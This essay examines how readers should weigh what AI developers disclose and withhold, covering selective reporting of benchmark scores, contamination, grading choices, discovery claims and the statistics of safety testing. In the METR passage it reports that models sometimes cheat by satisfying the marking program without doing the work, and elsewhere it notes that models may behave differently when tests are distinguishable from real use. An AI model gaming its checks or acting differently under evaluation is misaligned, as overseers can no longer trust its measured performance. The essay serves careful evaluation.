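Silence counts much more heavily against a developer when readers are surer that the evidence exists. A rule requiring developers to announce which tests they have completed, even without the results, would make readers surer, as in the lower rows of the table. The calculation assumes a fixed chance that evidence exists, but a developer that expects bad results can skip the test.

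When results come in degrees, unravelling begins as before but stops partway. Suppose that three in ten of Grossman's sellers do not know how many apples they have, and that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Sellers who know they have fewer than about 35 apples leave the label blank, and buyers are right to expect an average of about 35 apples in an unlabelled box. Buyers overestimate what the sellers with few apples have because they cannot tell them apart from the sellers who do not know.

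*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes cases where people are uncertain about what the sender of information knows, as well as about the facts. One of its examples is Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general who repeatedly told senators in 2007 that he could not recall events they asked about. Ten years later, his motives were still unclear. Outsiders face the same uncertainty when an AI company says it has not measured something.

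### When disclosure is costly

Unravelling also stops early when disclosure is costly. Dye calls information proprietary if its release could change the company's future earnings, which would be true of test logs that revealed how a developer trains its models. Suppose again that all of Grossman's sellers know their numbers, but that labelling a box costs a seller the value of 10 apples. A seller with 15 apples who labelled the box would keep the value of only 5. Every seller with fewer than 20 apples leaves the label blank, so buyers expect an average of 10 in an unlabelled box, and a seller with exactly 20 does equally well either way.

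When even an honest developer would lose something by disclosing its evidence, silence is still a bad sign, but it doesn't imply that the evidence is as bad as it could be. The more an honest developer would lose, the less silence reveals. A refusal to publish detailed results on biological weapons therefore reveals little. Refusing to say how many attempts lie behind a published score is more suspicious, because that number would be of almost no use to attackers or rivals. If a developer can show its evidence to an outsider in confidence, it has less to lose, so refusing even that should count more heavily against it.

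### When two sides hold evidence

In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994), an arbitrator decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify any evidence the parties submit but not how much each of them knows, so the unravelling argument "has no force". Shin nevertheless found equilibria in which the arbitrator can follow a simple rule based on a single probability distribution over the relevant facts. That distribution accounts for how well informed each party is likely to be, so the rule should change when one of them learns more.

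In a simplified example, the same developer has a 70% chance of having decisive evidence, and a critic who publishes only bad news has a 20% chance. Whether one has evidence does not depend on whether the other does. If both stay silent, a reader who started at 50% should move to 27%, slightly above the 23% without a critic. If the critic is as likely to have evidence as the developer, their silences cancel out and the reader should stay at 50%. If the critic has a 90% chance, the reader should move up to 75%. When both are silent, the reader should move away from the side that was more likely to have evidence. The silence of critics who have no access to a model is therefore very weak support for a claim that the model is safe.

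Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties was strictly better, even when the lone investigator was on average as well informed as they were, because the arbitrator could then allocate the burden of proof effectively. This is a reason to have some outsiders argue against the AI developer, as well as asking neutral experts for a report. The reason is weaker when those outsiders have no evidence of their own.

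### The best result out of ten

Developers more often publish some favourable results than say nothing, and the reader has to allow for how those results were selected. Suppose a good system passes any one test with probability 0.8, a bad system passes with probability 0.2, and the reader starts out 50% confident that the system is good. If the reader picks one test in advance and the system passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the reader's confidence should rise to 80%.

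Now suppose the developer runs ten tests and shows the reader one pass. A good system almost always passes at least one of the ten. A bad system fails all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it has at least one pass to show 89% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.89, or about 1.12, so the same result as before should now raise the reader's confidence that the system is good only to 53%.

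Milgrom analysed a similar case, in which the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman always shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. The table applies this reasoning to the ten tests, for a reader who can take in only a fixed number of results and sees only passes.

| Passes shown | Likelihood ratio if those were the only tests, picked in advance | Likelihood ratio if the developer chose the best from ten |
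|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (belief 80%) | 1.12 (53%) |
| 2 | 16 (94%) | 1.6 (62%) |
| 3 | 64 (98%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| 5 | 1,024 (99.9%) | 30 (97%) |

A single pass on a test picked in advance is better evidence than the best three results out of ten. Selected evidence can still be strong when there is enough of it, because a bad system seldom passes five tests out of ten.

The second column of ratios depends on the limit on what the developer could show. If the reader knows that there were ten tests and would have looked at all of them, a developer that shows only three passes has in effect admitted to seven failures. The likelihood ratio is then 1/256, which is strong evidence that the system is bad. Three passes can therefore be worth 64, 3.1 or 1/256, depending on how many tests the developer ran and how many it was free to report, and a reader who knows neither number cannot tell what they are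 worth. If the developer ran a hundred tests and could show only one, a chosen pass is worth almost nothing.

These figures assume the tests are independent, given the system's quality. Ten nearly identical tests would give the developer much less to choose from, so a selected pass would keep more of its value as evidence. Selection weakens the evidence most when results vary a lot by chance or when testers try many different settings.

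The remedy is to list in advance the results the developer must report. The list has to specify the model version, the harness and the number of attempts as well as the test, because a developer can select among any of these. It must also be written before the developer sees the results, because a developer that privately tries ten tests and then lists only the one its model passed has still selected its evidence. The developer then has to account for every item on the list, including tests that broke down or that it never finished. ARC Prize came close to this ideal when it published all twelve of its results for Astra.

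Developers who report against a fixed list can still include results they did not expect, as long as they label them as extra. Readers can then give full weight to the results on the list and discount the others. However, a list does not fix a badly designed test, and a developer who writes the list can still choose easy tests.

### Letting the reader choose what to check

Outsiders may have time to check only part of a developer's evidence. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies how to choose what to check. In its model, a speaker wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check just one. In one example, an employer has time to interview only one of an applicant's two previous employers. The listener cannot punish lies, so a speaker with a bad case will always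 claim to have a good one.

Suppose a speaker knows two facts, each a score between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely, and the listener should accept if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker, checks the first score and accepts if it is at least 1/2 makes the wrong decision 1/4 of the time. A listener who hears the speaker's claim and checks one of the two scores at random does no better. But if the speaker chooses which score to show, and the listener accepts only a score of at least 2/3, the error rate falls to 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule does better. Listeners should therefore sometimes let the claimant choose the evidence, provided they require a higher score to allow for that choice.

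In other cases the evaluator should choose at random which evidence to check. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each equally likely to work or not, and claims that at least two of them work. The evaluator has time to test only one. If the evaluator accepts the claim whenever the developer can show that safeguard 1 or safeguard 2 works, the decision is wrong in two of the eight possible cases, or 25%. Under the best rule, the developer names two safeguards that it says work, and the evaluator tests one of them at random. A true claim always passes. A developer with only one working safeguard has to name a broken one as well, and gets caught half the time. The error rate falls to 3/16, or about 19%.

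An evaluator should get a full and specific claim in writing before revealing what it will check. If the developer knew which safeguard the evaluator would test, it could list that one when it worked and add any others, whether or not they worked.

Someone who can check only one fact can make mistakes under any rule. For example, an employer wants to hire only applicants who did well in both of their previous jobs, but can check only one job per applicant. Of three applicants, one did well in both jobs, one only in the first and one only in the second. The other two can say whatever the good applicant says, and whichever job the employer checks, the applicant who did well only in that job gets through. If the employer rejects all three, the good applicant is wrongly rejected. The probabilities of a mistake about each of the three applicants therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein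 also showed that with two facts, the best rule never has an overall error rate above 1/3 and needs no randomisation more complicated than a fair coin toss.

In this model the evaluator's best rule is credible, meaning that if the developer responds to it in a certain optimal way, the evaluator has no reason to abandon it after hearing the developer's claim. The evaluator therefore does not need a reputation or a contract to make its threat of a random check believable.

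The model leaves out penalties, which would make random checks a stronger deterrent. Suppose a developer claims that all ten of its safeguards work when one does not, and an evaluator tests three at random. The false claim has a 70% chance of passing, so the check alone is poor protection. But if the developer would lose more than about 2.3 times as much from being caught as it would gain from passing, then making the false claim would leave it worse off on average.

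### Whether people are sceptical enough

All these results assume that readers make the right allowance for what they do not see. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this assumption with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. The researchers told participants that they would be paid privately in cash, and that the amount would depend on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance. They also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and asked receivers what they believed.

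Jin and colleagues found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much a sender withheld was strongly related to what that sender expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Senders who withheld information were counting on receivers to be too generous, and many receivers were. Receivers mostly acted in line with their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than failed to act on what they believed.

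In the apple example, such generosity leads buyers to overestimate what the unlabelled boxes contain. If buyers assume an unlabelled box holds 50 apples, every seller with fewer than 50 leaves the label blank, and the unlabelled boxes contain only about 25 on average. When buyers discover this and lower their estimate to 25, sellers with 25 to 50 apples start labelling their boxes. The average in the unlabelled boxes then falls to about 12, and after a few more rounds it is close to zero.

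This fits another result of the experiment, that many receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback. Buyers of apples get feedback every time they open a box. A customer who relies on an inflated capability claim may also find out fairly soon, but readers of safety claims may not find out until an accident years later, or may never learn what a developer withheld. A laboratory game is much simpler than an AI release, and professional evaluators may be warier than the people who played it. But the players at least knew that the sender had something to disclose. A published list of required results lets the public see when something is missing without having to interpret a developer's silence.

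## Scores and discoveries announced by the developer

A developer can raise a benchmark score by several points without saying anything false. It can choose which version of the model to report, which harness and how much computing power to use, how many attempts to allow and how to mark the answers. Each choice may be reasonable, and readers can adjust for most of them if they know what the developer chose.

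### The best of ten versions

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model on the same benchmark and publishes the highest of the ten scores. If the benchmark has 500 questions and each version gets about 70% of them right, chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of about 2 points, because √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) is about 0.02.

Each version has a 93% chance of scoring less than 3 points above its true ability, but the chance that all ten do is only about 50%. On average, the best of the ten scores 1.54 standard deviations too high, or about 3 points. A rival that tested only one version of an equally good model would appear to be about 3 points behind.

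| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Excess on a 500-question test (noise of 2 points) | Excess on a 50-question test (noise of 6.5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points | 14.6 points |

These figures assume that each version's luck is independent. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, and luck they all share moves their scores together, so picking the highest score does not select for it. If they share three quarters of the variance, the excess for ten versions on the longer test falls to about 1.5 points.

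The versions may also differ in ability. If their true abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points, as large as the noise, the highest scorer of ten beats the average by about 4.4 points, and half of that lead is real. The developer can test the winner again, preferably on new questions, to find out how much of its lead is real, and publish the second score.

METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR checked their gains carefully and found they were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. An agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest run is choosing the best of N runs, even if nobody intends to mislead.

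Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to win 64% of votes against an opponent instead of 50%. The researchers also entered several versions of their own on the live site and found that a company could gain an advantage even from identical or nearly identical versions.

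If each version collected 3,000 votes, for example, noise in the voting would not by itself produce a 100-point gain. The standard deviation of each score would be about 6 points, and the best of ten identical versions would score about 10 points above its true level. The rest of the gain would have to come from versions that voters liked better. Choosing the version voters like best is ordinary product development if the company releases that version. In April 2025, however, Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental chat version of its Llama 4 Maverick model and released a different version for download.

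### Harness, computing power and attempts

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two best scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, is much too large to be luck. The harness also affected efficiency. TNW reported that in the cases Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and were about 3.7 times faster.

The comparison with people also depends on the harness. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. On its launch page, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called this effectively human parity on the benchmark. Kamradt does not name the harness in the quotation, but a model that scored 62.7% could hardly have beaten the median tester on 96% of levels, so the result presumably comes from the Provider Adapter.

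More computing power can also raise a model's score. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. The extra computing power roughly halved the errors, which might be worth paying for in a medical diagnosis but not in a customer-service chat. The two scores are equally valid, but a rival's score is comparable only with the one that cost about the same.

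The number of attempts is easy to miss because it often appears only in a footnote or a column heading. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, highlighted OpenAI's report that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with a 70% chance of success on each attempt would get this score, because 1 − 0.3⁴ is about 0.992. But if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its score on a single attempt would also be 99.2%. The published figure is therefore consistent with any single-attempt score from about 70% to 99.2%.

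Counting the best of four attempts is fair when the user can recognise a success, as when someone looking for a flaw in a program can run each attack and see whether it works. A person asking for legal advice usually cannot tell which of four answers is right, so they need the single-attempt rate. If a task has to succeed every time, a model with a 70% success rate would succeed four times in a row only 24% of the time.

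### Who had seen the questions

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI wrote with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Only then did Epoch publicly disclose the funding, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, although it had agreed verbally not to train on them.

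In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%, some 15 points below OpenAI's own result. The gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power, and noted that OpenAI had tested on 180 problems while Epoch used a different set of 290. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Any of these differences could explain the lower score, so it does not show that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on the answers. But OpenAI had paid for the test and had seen the answers, so outsiders had only its word that it had kept that promise.

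When a test has public and held-out questions of equal difficulty, readers can estimate how much a model gained from seeing the public ones beforehand. Suppose a model scores 60% on the held-out questions and 68% on the public ones. If it has memorised a share c of the public questions and solves the rest at its usual rate, then 0.68 = c + (1 − c) × 0.60, so c is 20%. The estimate fails if the developer has also seen the held-out questions.

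### How the answers are marked

SWE-bench asks a model to repair real faults in open-source software, and marks each repair by running tests on the program. In 2024, OpenAI paid 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the problems, and they flagged 61% because the tests might reject a correct repair. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then published 500 problems that had passed the review, under the name SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had a best score of 16% on the original set and 33% on the new one.

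In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in the Verified set that models often failed. The earlier review had missed that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that fixed all 500 faults correctly but could not guess what the tests for those 82 problems required would score about 84%. A higher score may mean that the model has seen the answers. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

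METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, records how long the people took, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The result depends heavily on the chosen success rate, so a developer could truthfully advertise very different horizons for the same model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. On the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its results, those two figures imply about 7 minutes at 90%.

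Models sometimes cheat, for example by finding the program that marks the task and satisfying it without doing the work. A tester can count such runs as failures, leave them out or count them as successes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it gave three time horizons, depending on how it scored the cheating. Suppose that in 100 runs a model succeeds honestly 50 times, cheats 20 times and fails 30 times. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if those runs are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. If cheating raised the success rate by a similar amount for shorter and longer tasks, and the curve were as flat as Opus 4.5's, the highest of the three horizons would be about four times the lowest.

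When a model cheats on some test runs, counting those runs as failures is the safest way to support a claim that it can do a job, but a poor way to support a claim that it lacks a dangerous skill, because it may have been able to do the tasks honestly. Leaving those runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others.

### When the test runs out

Even a careful outside evaluator can struggle to measure a model that solves nearly every task on the test. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the test provided little evidence of the limits of its ability. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concluded that nobody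 could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real.

Scores also change when the test changes. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models that January with more tasks and new software, and every estimate moved somewhat, though generally within the earlier confidence intervals. Scores from the old and new tests are therefore not strictly comparable, even when the same organisation produced both. Some models have no METR score. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may skip releases, so a missing METR score is much weaker evidence than a developer's silence about its own tests.

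METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

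Developers have the best evidence on how far benchmark results carry over to real work. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work mattered at least as much as the length. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

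In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such data from OpenAI and Google as proof that benchmark-based forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do on real research. He blames a selection effect, since benchmarks are limited to tasks a computer can mark, which have a clear right answer, and real work is messier. OpenAI's figures do suggest that in October its agents had even odds of completing tasks of around two or three hours, whereas in February METR had estimated 12 hours for an older Anthropic model.

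But the comparison is rough. OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take its own researchers, who know the company's code. METR's human testers often had less background, so they may have needed more hours for equivalent work. OpenAI also chose the tasks and judged the results. Naam is probably right that a 12-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace 12 hours of an employee's work, but outsiders can't inspect the records needed to measure the gap.

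### Correct, new and found by the system

When a developer announces that its AI has made a discovery, it usually implies that the result is correct, that nobody had found it before, and that the system did most of the finding. Each claim needs different evidence. A computer can check a formal proof, and another laboratory can repeat an experiment. To establish that a result is new, somebody has to search the literature and ask specialists. To establish what the system contributed, somebody has to examine the prompts, the transcripts and the failed attempts, most of which the developer holds.

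In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician whose website listed the problems as open, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers rather than solving the problems itself. The answers were correct, and finding them was useful because the papers were obscure. Weil deleted his post.

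Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？* (roughly, "Is superintelligence near?"), argued more broadly that the mathematical results AI companies announced in the summer of 2026 proved less new than they had looked once experts examined them. They wrote before the larger announcements of October and November, which need judging separately.

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, shows how little an official grade covers. An experimental OpenAI model and a Google DeepMind model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI marked its model's proofs, while the olympiad's coordinators marked those from Google's model. The gold-medal threshold was 35, so a stricter marker who deducted one point would have put either model below it.

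OpenAI graded its own proofs, but publishing them made up for much of that weakness because other mathematicians could mark them too. Google's proofs were officially graded, but this did not make every part of its claim checkable. The olympiad's organisers said they could confirm that proofs were correct but could not validate the methods, such as how much computing power a company had used or whether people had helped.

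In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group of researchers in Copenhagen said they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude. Both statements could be true. Biologists can confirm what the enzymes do without learning where the idea came from. To trace the idea's origin, someone would have to compare the group's conversations with Claude to the material that Anthropic's researchers gave it, and find out whether those conversations had entered its training data. Only Anthropic could have all of these records.

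### What a machine-checked proof settles

Also in September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down. OpenAI's version includes an outside force acting on the fluid. The official prize problem accepts some breakdowns under a smooth force, so a result of this kind could still qualify. Readers have to compare the exact conditions to tell whether an announcement answers the prize problem or an easier one.

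On the same day, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in a personal capacity, posted papers on a similar breakdown in certain fluid equations. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". This dispute is about what people said to each other, so a proof checker cannot help resolve it.

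In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many came with computer-checkable proofs in Lean. OpenAI chose which manuscripts to publish, but this hardly matters for the results with Lean proofs, because selection cannot make a false proof pass the check. Selection matters more for the rest, which OpenAI warned could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted that confirming the solutions could take some time. Mathematicians could speed this up by checking a random sample. If they found no mistakes in a sample of 30, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the whole batch were wrong.

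Readers cannot tell from the 722 manuscripts how often the model succeeds. If it tried 1,000 problems, it solved up to 72% of them, and if it tried 100,000, less than 1%. Either result would be impressive, but they would imply very different chances of success for someone deciding whether to give the model a particular problem. Outsiders could not measure the rate because OpenAI had not released the model.

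The largest claim so far came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He posted a four-page statement and a Lean proof, but no version of the proof written for human readers. The machine-written draft was more than 250,000 pages long. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that the Lean archive contained about 175,000 files.

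Lean confirms that the theorem written in a file follows from the stated assumptions, but reviewers have to check that the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. If a mistaken definition left no zeros for the theorem to apply to, for instance, the theorem would be true but wouldn't prove the hypothesis. Reviewers also have to check that the author hasn't left a step unfinished or added a convenient assumption. These checks are much less work than reading the proof, because the statement and its definitions are shorter and Lean can list every assumption the theorem depends on.

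These checks went quickly. A day after the announcement, Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that the files had passed formal checks, including two by independent verifiers, with further tests still to come. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was right. By 26 November, Mowshowitz was treating it as established in *AI #196*, and Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, is deliberately slower, requiring publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

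Evidence about who found the proof is much weaker. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards a promising approach that built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He credited Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". But by his own admission he had yet to master Claude's share of the argument. He relied on an AI summary to describe it, and warned that the description "might make zero sense". He did not name the version of Claude he used.

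Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so he has the usual incentive to credit the model, but he could also be underrating his own contribution. Dated transcripts would help show how much each contributed. Anthropic could also give the same model his starting hints several more times to see how often it reaches the proof. It would have to use a version whose training ended before he posted the files, because a newer model might reproduce them from its training data. Developers that announce discoveries should therefore keep the exact model they used and the record of the work.

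### What a checkable report contains

Readers can check a score, or at least judge what it is worth, if the developer reports:

- the exact version of the model, and whether customers can use it;
- the version of the test and the number of questions, with who wrote them, who paid for them and who had seen them;
- the harness, its settings and any tools the model could use;
- the number of attempts at each question, and how the tester chose the final answer;
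- the cost or computing power;
- the marking rule, who applied it, and what they did about cheating and broken runs;
- every other version and set-up the developer tried on the test, with the scores and their margins of error.

For a discovery, the developer should also give the full prompts and say what people contributed, which earlier work the system had seen, and how many other problems it tried. If the developer cannot publish the transcripts, it can let an outsider read them.

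Most of this fits in a table at the back of a system card, and the essentials fit even in a headline. OpenAI could have written that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games at high reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $18,817, and that its best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%.

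## What tests can show about safety

The evidence for a safety claim is usually a set of tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a model fails each trial independently with the same small probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

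By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Requiring 99% confidence, or allowing one failure, increases the number of trials needed by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Trials for 95% confidence with one failure |
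|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

The 5% is a false-pass probability, the chance that a model whose failure rate is right at the limit passes anyway. The test can also reject good models. If the limit is one failure in a million trials, a model that fails only once in ten million still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million trials.

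Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that nobody suffered during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives the highest rate consistent with the data, which may be far above the true rate if the trial was small.

### The limit in older software

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with aircraft software, when regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that an observer with no prior opinion who sees t hours without a failure should give a 50:50 chance to another t hours without one. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would have to watch for a billion hours.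 Starting with an opinion helps less than one might hope, because someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without a failure must more or less believe in the million before the test begins.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a rare failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers with one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. The exception was a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait drops to 16 months.

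Language models are closer to this exception than flight controls are. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, so it can afford to test three million short exchanges, but perhaps not three million long tasks, which would cost $30 million at $10 each. The results also have to be marked. An automated marker that misses one failure in five raises the upper bound on the failure rate by a quarter, and if it wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers, people have about 3,000 false alarms to read.

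Aircraft certification does not rely on testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers first study the design until they have good reason to believe it contains no serious faults. If they are 95% confident of this and the system then completes n hours of testing without failure, the chance that it will run for another 10n hours without failure is about 96%, on the least favourable assumption about the other 5%. That chance was already at least 95% before the test, so nearly all the confidence comes from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for AI systems at present, because training produces the systems' inner workings and engineers cannot read them the way they read an aircraft's design.

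### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same. AI tests often violate all three assumptions.

If a developer runs 1,000 harmful prompts 1,000 times each and records no failures, the strength of the evidence depends on how much the model's answers vary between runs. If they vary at random, the test is close to a million independent trials, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three in a million. If each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the repeats add nothing, and the bound is about three in a thousand. Most tests fall somewhere between these cases, and readers can't tell where from a published total of "a million attempts". Rewording the same prompts by machine helps only to the extent that the new versions could cause failures for different reasons.

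Making tests resemble real use is harder. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from its reliability at another. An AI model is used under a wider range of conditions, including by people who want it to fail. A phrasing that defeats a safeguard might turn up by chance once in a million prompts, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Models may also behave differently when a test can be distinguished from real use.

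Testers need far fewer tests if they know where failures can occur. Suppose only one conversation in 1,000 touches on dangerous biology, and the failures that matter can happen only there. A random sample of three million conversations would include about 3,000 about dangerous biology. Testing 3,000 such conversations directly gives the same upper bound on the overall failure rate with a thousandth as many tests. But this relies on the assumption that these failures can't happen in the other 999 of every 1,000 conversations, which the tests do not check.

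A developer may also update the model, its instructions, its classifiers or its tools after the test, and an assistant with a memory changes as it is used. Strictly, every update resets the count of clean trials to zero. Most people would reasonably give some weight to results from a slightly older version, but how much is guesswork. A small change in code or training can have large effects, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two products are.

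### When the developer runs the tests

A developer should fix the failures it finds, but retesting with the same questions can make the fix look more effective than it is. Suppose a model fails 10 of 1,000 items and the developer trains it until it passes them all. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if the training fixed only those ten prompts, the true rate is still about 1%. A fresh set of 1,000 items would show about ten failures, with a 0.004% chance of showing none. An outsider with a held-out test can quickly expose such a patch.

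Successful repairs bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, making the average time between failures 3.7 times as long took nearly 12 times as much testing. They also cited data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for another program and estimated that it would need 23 repairs to reach the standard for flight, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, perhaps worse than the old one, and the only direct way to find out is to run the repaired system for a long time.

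Developers can also choose when to stop testing. Stopping early does no harm if the report gives the number of trials, since a shorter clean record gives a weaker bound, but restarting the count after a failure makes the result misleading. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and after each failure the tester blames the set-up, adjusts something irrelevant and begins again. On average it takes about 1,900 trials, including 19 failures, to get 300 clean ones in a row. The developer can then truthfully report 300 consecutive trials without a failure, which by the rule of three suggests a rate below 1%. A reader who saw all 1,900 trials would estimate the rate at about 1%.

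### How hard did they try?

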